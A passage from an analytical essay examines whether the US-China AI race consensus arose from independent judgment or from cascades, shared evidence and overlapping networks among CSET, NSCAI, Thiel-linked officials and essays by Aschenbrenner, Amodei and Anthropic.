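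A person who followed only their own signal would be wrong 33 per cent of the time, so the crowd does hardly better, however large it is. But if eleven people wrote down their signals before seeing anyone's choice, the majority would be wrong only about 12 per cent of the time. The exact size of the gap depends on people flipping a coin when the evidence is balanced. If they trusted their own signal instead, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall to 20 per cent, because the second choice would then always reveal a signal.

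Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory in 1997, using the same odds. An urn held three balls, two of one kind and one of another. Six students took turns privately drawing a ball, putting it back and publicly guessing which kind was in the majority, and they earned money for correct guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses leaned far enough to one side to make one possible. Hung and Plott repeated the experiment in *Information Cascades* (2001) and also saw substantial cascades. One of their versions paid people to match the others' reports, which is perhaps closer to office life.

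Uniform behaviour does not prove a cascade, because people in a herd also act alike. In a herd, a person with strong enough contrary evidence would break away, whereas in a cascade no private evidence anyone might have would change their choice. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, separated the two by asking people for their beliefs as well as their choices. An interviewer could similarly ask a congressional aide what report about Beijing's plans, if any, would change her mind.

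The model's most useful prediction is that a public fact weaker than one person's private signal can break a cascade, even after millions have joined. A cascade does not grow stronger after its first few members, because later ones only copied. Penalties for dissent and a taste for conformity, by contrast, hold people more firmly as their numbers grow. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when signals are right three times in four, the crowd ends up in the right cascade 81 per cent of the time without public information, and 98 per cent of the time with an average of ten public signals for every thousand people. They suggest hybrid corn in one New Mexico village as a possible case of a cascade that broke. The share of growers planting it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent two years later, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse.

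The cascade model fits AI policy only partly, because people in the field publish their reasons at length. If everyone could see all the earlier signals, contrary evidence would accumulate and eventually change the majority's view. But many endorsements, such as a signature on an open letter or a line in a hearing, show only which side someone has taken. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result showing that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the right one. An expert who estimates a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first therefore gives colleagues much more information than one who only signs or declines to sign a letter.

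The claim about Beijing's aims allows a rough test for the fragility expected of a cascade. Transformer pointed out that China's most comprehensive AI plan does not mention AGI. People who had merely copied the claim should have dropped it fairly easily on learning that. But someone who expects Beijing to keep an AGI programme secret has a reason to go on believing it, so persistence alone does not rule out a cascade.

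### Fifty experts who count as two

Shared evidence causes a related problem even when nobody copies anybody. Fifty experts who read the same three reports will tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement is worth less than that of fifty people who investigated separately. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. A common formula for that smaller number is

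n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of experts and r is the average correlation between their errors. With fifty experts and r = 0.5, it gives 50 / 25.5, or about two. With r = 0.1 it gives between eight and nine. The result can never exceed 1/r, so a thousand experts with r = 0.5 would still count as two.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average would scatter if the exercise were repeated. If each estimate has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. When every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance rises to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent experts whose average would have this same variance.

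The derivation assumes that all the experts are equally reliable and gives them equal weight. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) sets out the simplest version, which also assumes the same correlation between every pair of experts' errors. That is unlikely when some experts share an office and others have never met. The formula also measures only scatter, so it misses any bias the experts share. If all fifty are too alarmed by the same amount, their average will be off by that amount, however many independent opinions they count as.

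The formula also doesn't determine how often a majority vote will be right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* gives the case of a crowd that sometimes copies a single signal and otherwise judges independently. Suppose fifty experts, each right two times in three, copy one signal half the time and judge independently the other half. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so by the formula they are equivalent to about two independent experts. Two independent experts who settled ties with a coin would be wrong 33 per cent of the time, but the majority of the fifty would be wrong only about 17 per cent of the time, because it is almost always right when they judge independently.

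Measuring r requires questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) recorded which of 1,000 test items each of nine AI models from seven model families got wrong, and found that the nine were worth about two independent votes. Nobody can check experts' views of Beijing's intentions against known answers, but an investigator could score the same experts on forecasts that have come due, such as how many chips Huawei would make by a certain date, and use the correlation between their errors as a rough guide to r.

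A low effective number is not evidence that the experts are wrong. If fifty people rely on the same accurate production figures, their opinions will be highly correlated and also right. Their agreement adds little evidence beyond the figures, so the quality of the figures matters more than how many people cite them.

### Doubts that nobody voices

In the cases so far, people who agreed in public also believed what they said. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what the others privately think. The usual case, which social scientists have described since Katz and Allport's work in the early twentieth century, is a norm that many members dislike but follow because each thinks the others support it. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites an example from foreign policy, in which most Americans preferred that the United States act with other countries, while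 many of them wrongly believed that the majority wanted it to act alone.

Solomon Asch's conformity experiments show how much people's public answers can differ from their private ones. Asch asked people to match lines by length, which they normally got wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. When he had everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer, the error rate rose to 36.8 per cent. When one other person answered correctly, errors fell by three-quarters. In related experiments, people made far fewer errors when they could answer privately.

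Silence of this kind can spread from person to person, which Sunstein calls a reputational cascade. In his example, A believes waste dumps are dangerous, B doubts it but agrees to keep A's good opinion, and C, who also has doubts, sees two people who seem to believe it and goes along. From outside, this looks just like a cascade of sincere beliefs. It also resembles groupthink, but the members of Janis's groups mostly persuaded themselves, while people in a reputational cascade still have private doubts.

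Researchers can detect pluralistic ignorance only by asking people both what they think and what they suppose their colleagues think, then comparing the answers. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, measures this gap. The survey has to be anonymous, and respondents have to trust that it is, because *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that the people concerned are reluctant to reveal their views to anyone. Senate aides whose names were recorded next to their answers would probably just repeat the public consensus.

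Such a consensus may not collapse when people learn what others really think. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* found that people in 11 countries underestimated how many others believed in climate change, by amounts ranging from 7.5 per cent in Indonesia to 20.8 per cent in Brazil. Telling them the real figures changed little beyond a slight increase in willingness to speak up, which was small enough to be chance. If many officials privately doubt the race consensus, publishing that fact might therefore change what they say before it changes any policy.

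### What would separate the explanations

Surveys of private opinion alone cannot distinguish groupthink from polarization, an informational cascade or good evidence, because any of these can produce sincere belief. Even people who profit from a claim may believe it. The order in which people adopted the belief is more informative, but public records show only when someone first stated it publicly, which may be years after they made up their mind.

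Reactions to new facts are the most informative, provided the investigator judges beforehand how strong the facts are. Because well-informed people also change their minds quickly when the evidence is strong, only a large reversal after minor news suggests a cascade. Several processes may also have acted on the same belief in turn. A few early judgments could have started it, discussion could have strengthened it, and fear for their careers could now be keeping doubters quiet. The comparison below therefore works best on one claim and one group at a time.

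| Explanation | Private views | Order of adoption | Response to new facts | Data that would tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Mostly sincere, with some doubts withheld | Members converge in meetings, often after the leader gives a view | They explain warnings away | Minutes, drafts and members' own accounts |
| Group polarization | Sincere, and more extreme than before the discussion | Like-minded people gather first, then move further together | They move back if they hear good new arguments from the other side | Anonymous opinions from before and after a discussion |
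| Information cascade | Sincere, but few people have evidence of their own | One after another, with the first few deciding the outcome | A small public fact can reverse the belief | Dated endorsements, and what each person knew at the time |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Many doubt, and overestimate how many others believe | Public agreement spreads as dissent comes to look lonely | Facts about China change little in public; one open dissenter may change more | Anonymous answers about one's own view and about colleagues' views |
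| Material interest | Sincere or not | Those who stand to gain speak first, or when they begin to gain | The arguments change but the conclusion stays, until the interest changes | Funding records, and the views of people with opposite interests |
| Common good evidence | Sincere, and people can say what persuaded them | Belief follows the release of evidence, in circles with little contact | People revise in proportion to the evidence, in either direction | Separate judgments by outsiders given the same evidence, and records of past forecasts |

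## Mapping the ties between AI labs, think tanks and government

To judge how independently people in AI policy came to agree, an investigator needs to know who worked together, who wrote together and who funded them. Reporters have often described parts of this network, but they usually start with an official who already interests them and trace that person's connections. This method will find a network around almost anyone who has spent ten years in Washington.

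### Choosing people before looking at their ties

A better map starts with people chosen without regard to their connections, ideally from a complete list that somebody else drew up, such as the staff roster of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2023). For each person, the investigator records past and later jobs with dates, those employers' funders, co-authored papers and board seats. A line connects two people if they were at the same institution in the same years. The dates matter because two people who worked for Facebook a decade apart may never have met.

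Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so nine people make 36. The network's density is the share of those pairs joined by a line. Density can mislead, because four people from one think tank make six connected pairs through a single shared institution. The investigator therefore counts shared institutions as well, then looks for bridges, people whose removal would split the map into separate parts. Bridges are good people to interview because an argument that spread from one circle to another may have passed through them.

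Different kinds of tie need separate columns, because a joint article proves that two people agreed on something, while a grant proves only that somebody paid. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) praised the scope and timing of that year's chip rules. Kevin Wolf was then a fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Martijn Rasser now works for a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded. The article does connect the two men, but it came out two months after the rules, so it cannot have shaped them.

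### The 2021 commission and its alumni

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Its *Final Report* names 15 commissioners, including Schmidt as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as vice chair. Four others came from companies that sell cloud computing: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, was also a commissioner.

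The National Security Commission on AI sent its report to Congress in March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Schmidt and Work summarized the main findings in their covering letter, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. They warned that America was unprepared and wrote that China was already a peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and that the United States had to win the competition. They wanted $40 billion for AI research. They also wanted perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, because a single plant 110 miles from China made most of the world's most advanced chips.

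This is an early statement of the race consensus, but it doesn't make all five claims. The letter doesn't mention AGI or a Chinese plan to reach it first. In the executive summary, the commissioners wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". Four years later, the Trump administration's Action Plan did compare the two races.

Schmidt said the recommendations distilled the views of "hundreds and hundreds of experts", VentureBeat reported. NSCAI's *Staff List* names about sixty outside contributors. Two of them, Jeffrey Ding and Elsa Kania, specialise in Chinese technology, so the commission had at least some contact with people who study the country. An investigator would need drafts or interviews to learn whether anyone took their advice. The unanimous vote also does not show whether any commissioner withheld doubts.

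After the commission closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue its work. SCSP's *Who We Are* lists at least 11 of the commission's 44 staff, as well as a former intern. Jennifer Sheehan's SCSP biography doesn't mention the commission, so her link to it emerged only from comparing the list with the commission's own staff list. Robert Work is on SCSP's board of advisers, and other employees came from CSET, RAND and Schmidt's own charities. But many of the staff came from elsewhere, including the CIA, the State Department and Senate committees.

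### How five officials made the chip controls

Christopher McGuire, who led research at the commission, went to the Biden White House, where he worked on the October 2022 export controls. Those controls are the best-documented decision this network took part in. The Wire China (2025) interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymously, about how the controls originated and what happened to them later.

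The idea grew out of a failure in Trump's first term. In 2019 the Commerce Department barred the Chinese company Huawei from buying American technology without a licence. Suppliers got round the ban by arguing that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the department turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere if their production involves American technology. McGuire recalled realising that the United States had a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and now had the regulatory tools to use it. The commission recommended export controls. Separately, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, who all worked under Matheny at CSET, co-wrote reports in which they called on America and its allies to restrict chips and chipmaking equipment.

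By 2021 all five had joined the administration. They had instructions to begin work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them. They extended the plan to AI chips and used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign companies from supplying what American companies no longer could. Chhabra, whom several former officials describe as a key architect of the controls, secured the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. Biden told the team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general, but to "use a scalpel" and keep the controls narrow.

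Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies also make the equipment, were going slowly. Nvidia was preparing full production of its most powerful chip, the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China fired missiles into the surrounding waters. A former official said this made steps already under way more urgent. That month the administration privately told Nvidia it would need licences to sell two of its leading chips, and on 7 October it published the full controls without waiting for the allies.

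Three weeks earlier, Sullivan had explained the new policy in a speech at SCSP's technology summit. The commission had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Sullivan said that a couple of generations was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The White House policy therefore went further than the commission had recommended.

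Chhabra gave a fuller account of the reasoning in September 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said language model development had been a big focus in 2022, but the easiest thing for people to understand was that such chips go into computers that model nuclear explosions or help design weapons. The chips were used that way, though not at a scale the controls would really affect. Anyone who relied only on the official justification would therefore underestimate how much expectations about AI had mattered. Chhabra also defended Sullivan's goal by comparing it with the Cold War, when the United States and its allies did not aim to keep the Soviet Union a fixed two generations behind.

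*A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in The Cairo Review, charges that former CSET officials drove the policy and heavily influenced Sullivan. It also alleges that nobody brought together a wider group who understood China's politics and economy, supply chains and the companies' plans. Janis would call this insulation, one of the better-supported causes of poor group decisions, but the essay cites no minutes or interviews to support the allegation. The five did not work alone, since The Wire China's account includes four departments, Biden's calls for restraint and months of negotiation with allies.

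Officials later disagreed about where to set the limits on chip exports. When they revised the controls in 2023, the Commerce Department, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip essentially equivalent to the A800, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the first rules. The three other departments and the White House refused.

### One foundation behind several institutions

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the centre's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Transformer reports that the foundation also funded RAND, which Matheny now runs, and the Horizon fellowships, which placed AI fellows in congressional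 offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation also has links to the frontier labs. It gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021.

The Examiner obtained government documents about Buchanan's appointment. Matheny hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that fellows hired this way might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff. He also said that Trump had used the same law to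 hire AI experts.

The order of events counts against the simplest version of Cruz's charge. Matheny asked a House committee for controls on chipmaking equipment in September 2020, before Anthropic existed, so he was not then promoting its interests. Chhabra's later career doesn't show that he was promoting them in government either. He became Anthropic's head of national security policy after leaving the White House, and has testified to Congress on its behalf for tighter controls, but the company may have hired him because he already held that view. PD Soros' *About Tarun Chhabra* shows how much of his career came before any connection with Moskovitz's money. He wrote speeches for the defence secretary from 2013 to 2015, worked on Obama's National Security Council until 2017, and then spent two years at the think tank Brookings before joining CSET. According to ICAS's *Tarun Chhabra*, he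 had worked closely with many of Biden's senior foreign policy staff. Those contacts alone could explain his appointment in 2021.

### The circle around the Trump White House

A different set of people wrote the Trump administration's AI policy. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in the executive branch, traces their careers in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a series of hostile but detailed profiles. The profiles record that Michael Kratsios worked for two of Peter Thiel's investment firms before joining the first Trump administration. He was managing director of Scale AI, which prepares training data, between the two Trump presidencies, then returned to government to run OSTP. Jacob Helberg, now an under secretary of state, advised the chief executive of Palantir, the military software company Thiel co-founded, from 2023 to 2025.

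David Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal, another company Thiel co-founded, and later started the investment firm Craft Ventures. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz until November 2024. According to the Revolving Door Project's profile of Krishnan, he has said that Sacks recruited him to the White House. Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios worked on the 2025 Action Plan.

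Helberg organized gatherings that began as an informal dinner in Washington for members of Congress and a few Silicon Valley insiders who shared an American nationalism and a hostility to China. Thiel's venture firm later helped pay for them, according to the Daily Herald's *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*. Helberg also co-founded the Hill & Valley Forum, an annual meeting of legislators and technology investors. In July 2025 the forum and Sacks's podcast hosted "Winning the AI Race", an event to mark the Action Plan. Fortune (2025) lists Sacks and Helberg on stage, with Kratsios, Vice President JD Vance and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among the guests.

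The forum also connects this circle with labs that openly disagree with it about selling chips to China. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke there in May 2025 and argued that DeepSeek would be a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Speaking at the same forum is a weak tie, though. In *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality*, Schwartz describes turf battles and clashing views among administration officials as well.

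In 2026 the circle lost much of its formal power. Sacks resigned as AI adviser in March but remained co-chair of the president's science council. Krishnan left in June to start an outside institution on AI policy (Constantin, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, 2026). By then influence had shifted to officials such as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

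If the belief in a race had depended on a few advisers, these departures should have weakened it, but in September Trump still refused the labs' call for a slowdown. This is weak evidence, because Krishnan stayed on as an outside adviser and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council is said to be carrying on both men's work. The president may also have held the view all along.

### Counting shared employers

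The table covers nine officials: the five The Wire China names in its account of how the 2022 controls began, and the four Trump appointees whose company ties Transformer describes. A line counts only if two people were at the same institution in overlapping years, outside the administration they served.

| Official | Main posts outside that administration | Role in government | Shares an institution with |
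|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | CSET, the 2021 commission, RAND | Biden White House, 2021–22 | Chhabra, Buchanan, Khan, McGuire |
| Tarun Chhabra | Brookings, CSET, Anthropic | National Security Council, 2021–25 | Matheny, Buchanan, Khan |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET and Georgetown | Biden White House | Matheny, Chhabra, Khan |
| Saif Khan | CSET | Biden White House | Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan |
| Christopher McGuire | The 2021 commission | Biden White House | Matheny |
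| David Sacks | PayPal, Craft Ventures | AI adviser to Trump until March 2026 | None |
| Sriram Krishnan | Facebook, Andreessen Horowitz | AI adviser, Trump White House, until June 2026 | None |
| Michael Kratsios | Clarium Capital, Thiel Capital, Scale AI | Director of OSTP | None |
| Jacob Helberg | Palantir, Hill & Valley Forum | Under secretary of state | None |

Seven of the ten pairs among the Biden officials share an institution, and in six of those seven it is CSET. The seventh pair is McGuire and Matheny, and McGuire has no recorded tie to the other three officials. None of the six pairs among the Trump officials shares an institution, and neither does any of the 20 pairs of one Biden and one Trump official.

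The Trump officials' score of zero depends heavily on the rule for counting ties. Sacks, Kratsios and Helberg worked in different years at different companies that Thiel founded or co-founded. If a common founder counts as a tie, three of the six pairs have one. Adding Vance, who was a principal at another of Thiel's firms, raises this to six pairs out of ten. Thiel also put $15 million behind Vance's Senate campaign, which would appear in the funding column. Someone who chose the rule after looking at these careers could make the Trump circle appear tightly connected or completely unconnected.

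The selection of people is also a weakness. The Wire China named the five Biden officials while describing the influence of CSET and the commission, so their density was bound to be high. A fairer list would include everyone in the White House and the four departments who had to approve the October 2022 rule. It would include far more people with no link to CSET, so the density would almost certainly be lower.

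These records show no ties between the two administrations. If they are roughly complete, two groups with different employers and funders both concluded that America must beat China at AI, which makes it harder to attribute the whole consensus to one close-knit group. The two groups may still have read the same essays or responded to the same mood in Congress, and some people did work for presidents of both parties. Liza Tobin, for example, was a China director on the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden.

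### Compared with what?

Even a perfect count for AI would mean little without the same count for another field. Washington has long drawn officials from a small number of universities and think tanks. In 2021 the newsletter of Harvard's Belfer Center listed alumni who were joining the Biden administration, including Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control, and Sasha Baker, who was in charge of strategic planning at the National Security Council. If the officials behind a nuclear treaty or a vaccine programme share employers just as often, then seven pairs in ten is normal for American policymaking.

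Suppose half of the people qualified to design chip controls in 2021 had worked at CSET. If the White House had picked five qualified people at random, the chance that at least four came from CSET would be about 19 per cent, which is unremarkable. If only a tenth had worked there, the chance would be about one in 2,000, and the concentration would need explaining. Whether it does depends on the size of the qualified pool, and I know of no count of it.

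Published trackers do not supply the missing comparison. By early August 2026, Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had identified 98 former Biden officials who work for AI companies or sit on their boards. The researchers judged the officials' seniority from their titles and duties, and checked their careers against biographies and government records. The project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts 22 former officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir.

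These figures are useful for finding people, but they cannot show whether Biden's officials were unusually likely to join the AI industry, because the list includes only people who did. To find that out, the researchers would have to start with all senior officials and also count those who went to banks, law firms and universities. Baker is also on the list because she now works on national security policy at OpenAI, though her career fits the arms control map equally well.

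### What a tie can and cannot prove

Defenders of these appointments say the same names kept recurring because few people understood both AI and national security in 2021. Schmidt and Work had called the shortage of skilled people the government's "most conspicuous AI deficit", and Congress passed the personnel law that Matheny used for hard-to-fill posts. The shortage is a good explanation for much of the overlap, but the range of opinion may still have been narrow, because whoever pays to train specialists in a new field also influences which specialists there are to hire. A government short of experts on chips could still have consulted experts on China's economy, who were not especially scarce and whose field was not new.

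Funders also support people who disagree with one another. Transformer's article attacks the race story and criticises the influence of CSET, RAND and their donors, yet Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also supports the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The Examiner makes the related point that donors often choose people who already share their views, in which case the money helps spread an opinion the recipients already held. To tell whether a grant changed anyone's mind, an investigator would compare what the recipients wrote before and after it, and what similar researchers wrote without one.

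Showing influence takes separate evidence, ideally a draft that changed after a particular person commented on it or an official's account of being persuaded. The Wire China comes closest, reporting that former officials credit Chhabra with pushing the controls through. But given the team's early instructions and Sullivan's support, it is unclear whether the former CSET researchers persuaded their superiors or were hired because their superiors already agreed with them.

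Much of the reporting on these ties comes from people who have ties of their own or have taken a side in the argument. Transformer discloses its funding. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* discloses that its reporter's fiancé works at Anthropic. The Revolving Door Project calls its subjects villains. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" spends $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. Readers can check employment dates and grant totals from any of these sources against public records, but the sources' judgments about who influenced whom deserve more caution, particularly when the only evidence is that two people once had the same employer.

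## Tracing the argument back to a few essays and reports

Officials who never shared an employer may still have read the same few texts. If both administrations took their view of China from one essay, their agreement adds little to whatever evidence that essay contains. Citation tracing can show how much evidence there is. An investigator takes a statement about China's aims, looks up the sources it cites, then the sources those cite, and continues until a source cites nothing further for the claim.

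### How to trace a claim

1. Write down the exact statement, who made it and when, and decide which claim it supports. Heavy Chinese spending on AI is evidence that China is a serious competitor (claim 1), but it does not show that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first (claim 2).
2. Read each cited source and check that it supports the statement.
3. Follow each trail to its end. That may be an observation, such as a budget, a customs record or an interview with someone who was present. It may also be an argument, or a bare assertion.
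4. Merge the trails that end in the same place, and count the separate observations that remain.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, says that a regime whose AI gained a new military ability, such as coordinating drone swarms, could deploy it within weeks. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, traced the citation for this claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons had shrunk to weeks. That observation is about a country already at war, so it is weak evidence about the Chinese army.

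### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, in June 2024. He makes his argument about China in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*.

Aschenbrenner starts with military power. He argues that superintelligence would give its owner the equivalent of billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. His example of what a technological lead is worth is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, guided weapons and stealth. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.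 He expects such a lead to work even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers.

Aschenbrenner is worried about a rival that could disarm the United States outright. Technological superiority does not win every war, as the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 showed, but that was a limited war and not the kind of threat he describes.

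He conceded that Chinese labs were behind in 2024, but argued that China could catch up by building more than America and stealing what it had not invented. By his figures, Huawei's Ascend 910B chip cost about $17,000 and performed much like Nvidia's A100. Nvidia's newer H100 was about three times as good and cost $20,000 to $25,000, so China was paying two to three times as much for the same computing power. He thought China could afford that, since chip manufacturing makes up a small part of the cost of a data centre. China had also built roughly as much new electricity capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total. He considered security at American labs so poor that Chinese agents could easily steal the key methods, which someone could explain in an hour's call.

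Finally, he argues that a country two years ahead can stop for six months to make sure it controls its systems, while a country two months ahead cannot. He doubts that a treaty could provide that time, because a country that cheated for a few months might win everything. He therefore wants America to build a long lead and offer China a deal once it is clear that China will lose. China would accept rules on safety and proliferation in return for non-interference and a share of the benefits.

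The argument does not require China to be racing already, which makes it stronger than many restatements of it. Aschenbrenner describes what will happen "if and when" the Communist Party wakes up to AGI. He tells readers to plan for an all-out Chinese effort, but says he does not know the Party's intentions. If losing would be permanent, even a moderate chance of such an effort might justify preparing for it. But anyone who cites the chapter as evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI is treating a planning assumption as a fact. The closest the chapter comes to evidence about the leadership's thinking is a footnote saying that worries about Chinese dependence on American open-source models have reached the premier.

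### Amodei, Anthropic and the case for a lead

Dario Amodei reached a similar conclusion in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. Most of the essay is about medicine and prosperity. In the part on peace, he worries that AI will help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance, and sees no reason to expect the technology to favour democracy by itself. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority to pressure other countries and access to AI's benefits to win them over, until even its rivals were better off joining than competing.

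Amodei credited the term to a forthcoming RAND paper that readers could not yet consult in October 2024. His strategy resembles Aschenbrenner's, and both men cite the precedent of sharing peaceful nuclear technology in return for cooperation. They may have shared a source, or they may have thought of the same Cold War example independently.

In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 led many people to conclude that chip controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls steadily, so a cheaper Chinese model roughly fit the trend. Companies spend the savings on more capable models, which keeps demand for chips rising. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, both countries would have such AI; if not, the United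 States and its allies would have it alone for a while, and might make the lead last by using AI to build better AI.

Some readers thought Amodei was underrating DeepSeek. In an online discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a commenter asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, a related model that the ARC Prize team, which runs a well-known reasoning test, considered more significant than R1. A few days after the essay, Amodei discussed China and export controls with Jordan Schneider in the podcast interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (2025). The essay and the interview count as one source for his argument, because both come from him.

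Anthropic's 2026 paper also argues that it matters where the best AI is built because powerful AI could replace the large numbers of people dictators have always needed to watch and coerce everyone else. The company says Chinese labs have stayed close by using smuggled and offshore chips and through "distillation", or training a model on another model's outputs. In the paper's account, if Washington closed both routes, America might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would give it more time for safety work and a stronger position in talks with Beijing. If Washington does nothing, Chinese models stay only months behind, run on cheap hardware in much of the developing world and strengthen the Party's army and police. The paper warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but continues to use it.

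Some of the argument's claims trace back to independent evidence. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The charges are unproven, but the prosecutors and reporters worked separately, so their findings count as two observations. The evidence on distillation comes largely from American labs, which are both the alleged victims and competitors, although a former ByteDance researcher also called distillation a shortcut.

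Anthropic treats its Chinese sources unevenly. It suspects that officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence Washington. But it accepts the word of executives who say a shortage of chips is holding them back, even though those who want to buy Nvidia's chips also have a motive for what they say.

Ding also disputes the assumption that China would put equally good AI to use faster than America would. He notes that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and that armies took decades to adopt electricity. He also mocks the company's timing, because Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 has become 2028. This is a little unfair, since the original period had not ended when Ding wrote. His historical cases also differ from AI because those technologies could not help improve themselves. Ding answers that organisations still have to adapt. When OpenAI's engineers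 built a product entirely from AI-written code, they spent every Friday for a time cleaning up the code.

### A deterrence paper and a scenario

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They accept that superintelligence could give one state dominance, and conclude that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to build it alone, with cyberattacks or, ultimately, strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be a mistake because China would easily notice it and have strong reason to stop it. They still want America to compete, by making its own chips and keeping advanced ones away from dangerous users. They therefore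 accept claim 3 but reject the sprint to superintelligence that others derive from it.

Schmidt also chaired the 2021 commission. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), the political scientist Jon Lindsay discusses a book Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie. Lindsay says they assume that AGI will be decisive and that states will rush to get it first. Schmidt had co-authors on the commission's report, the book and the strategy paper, but because he worked on all three, an investigator should not count them as independent judgments.

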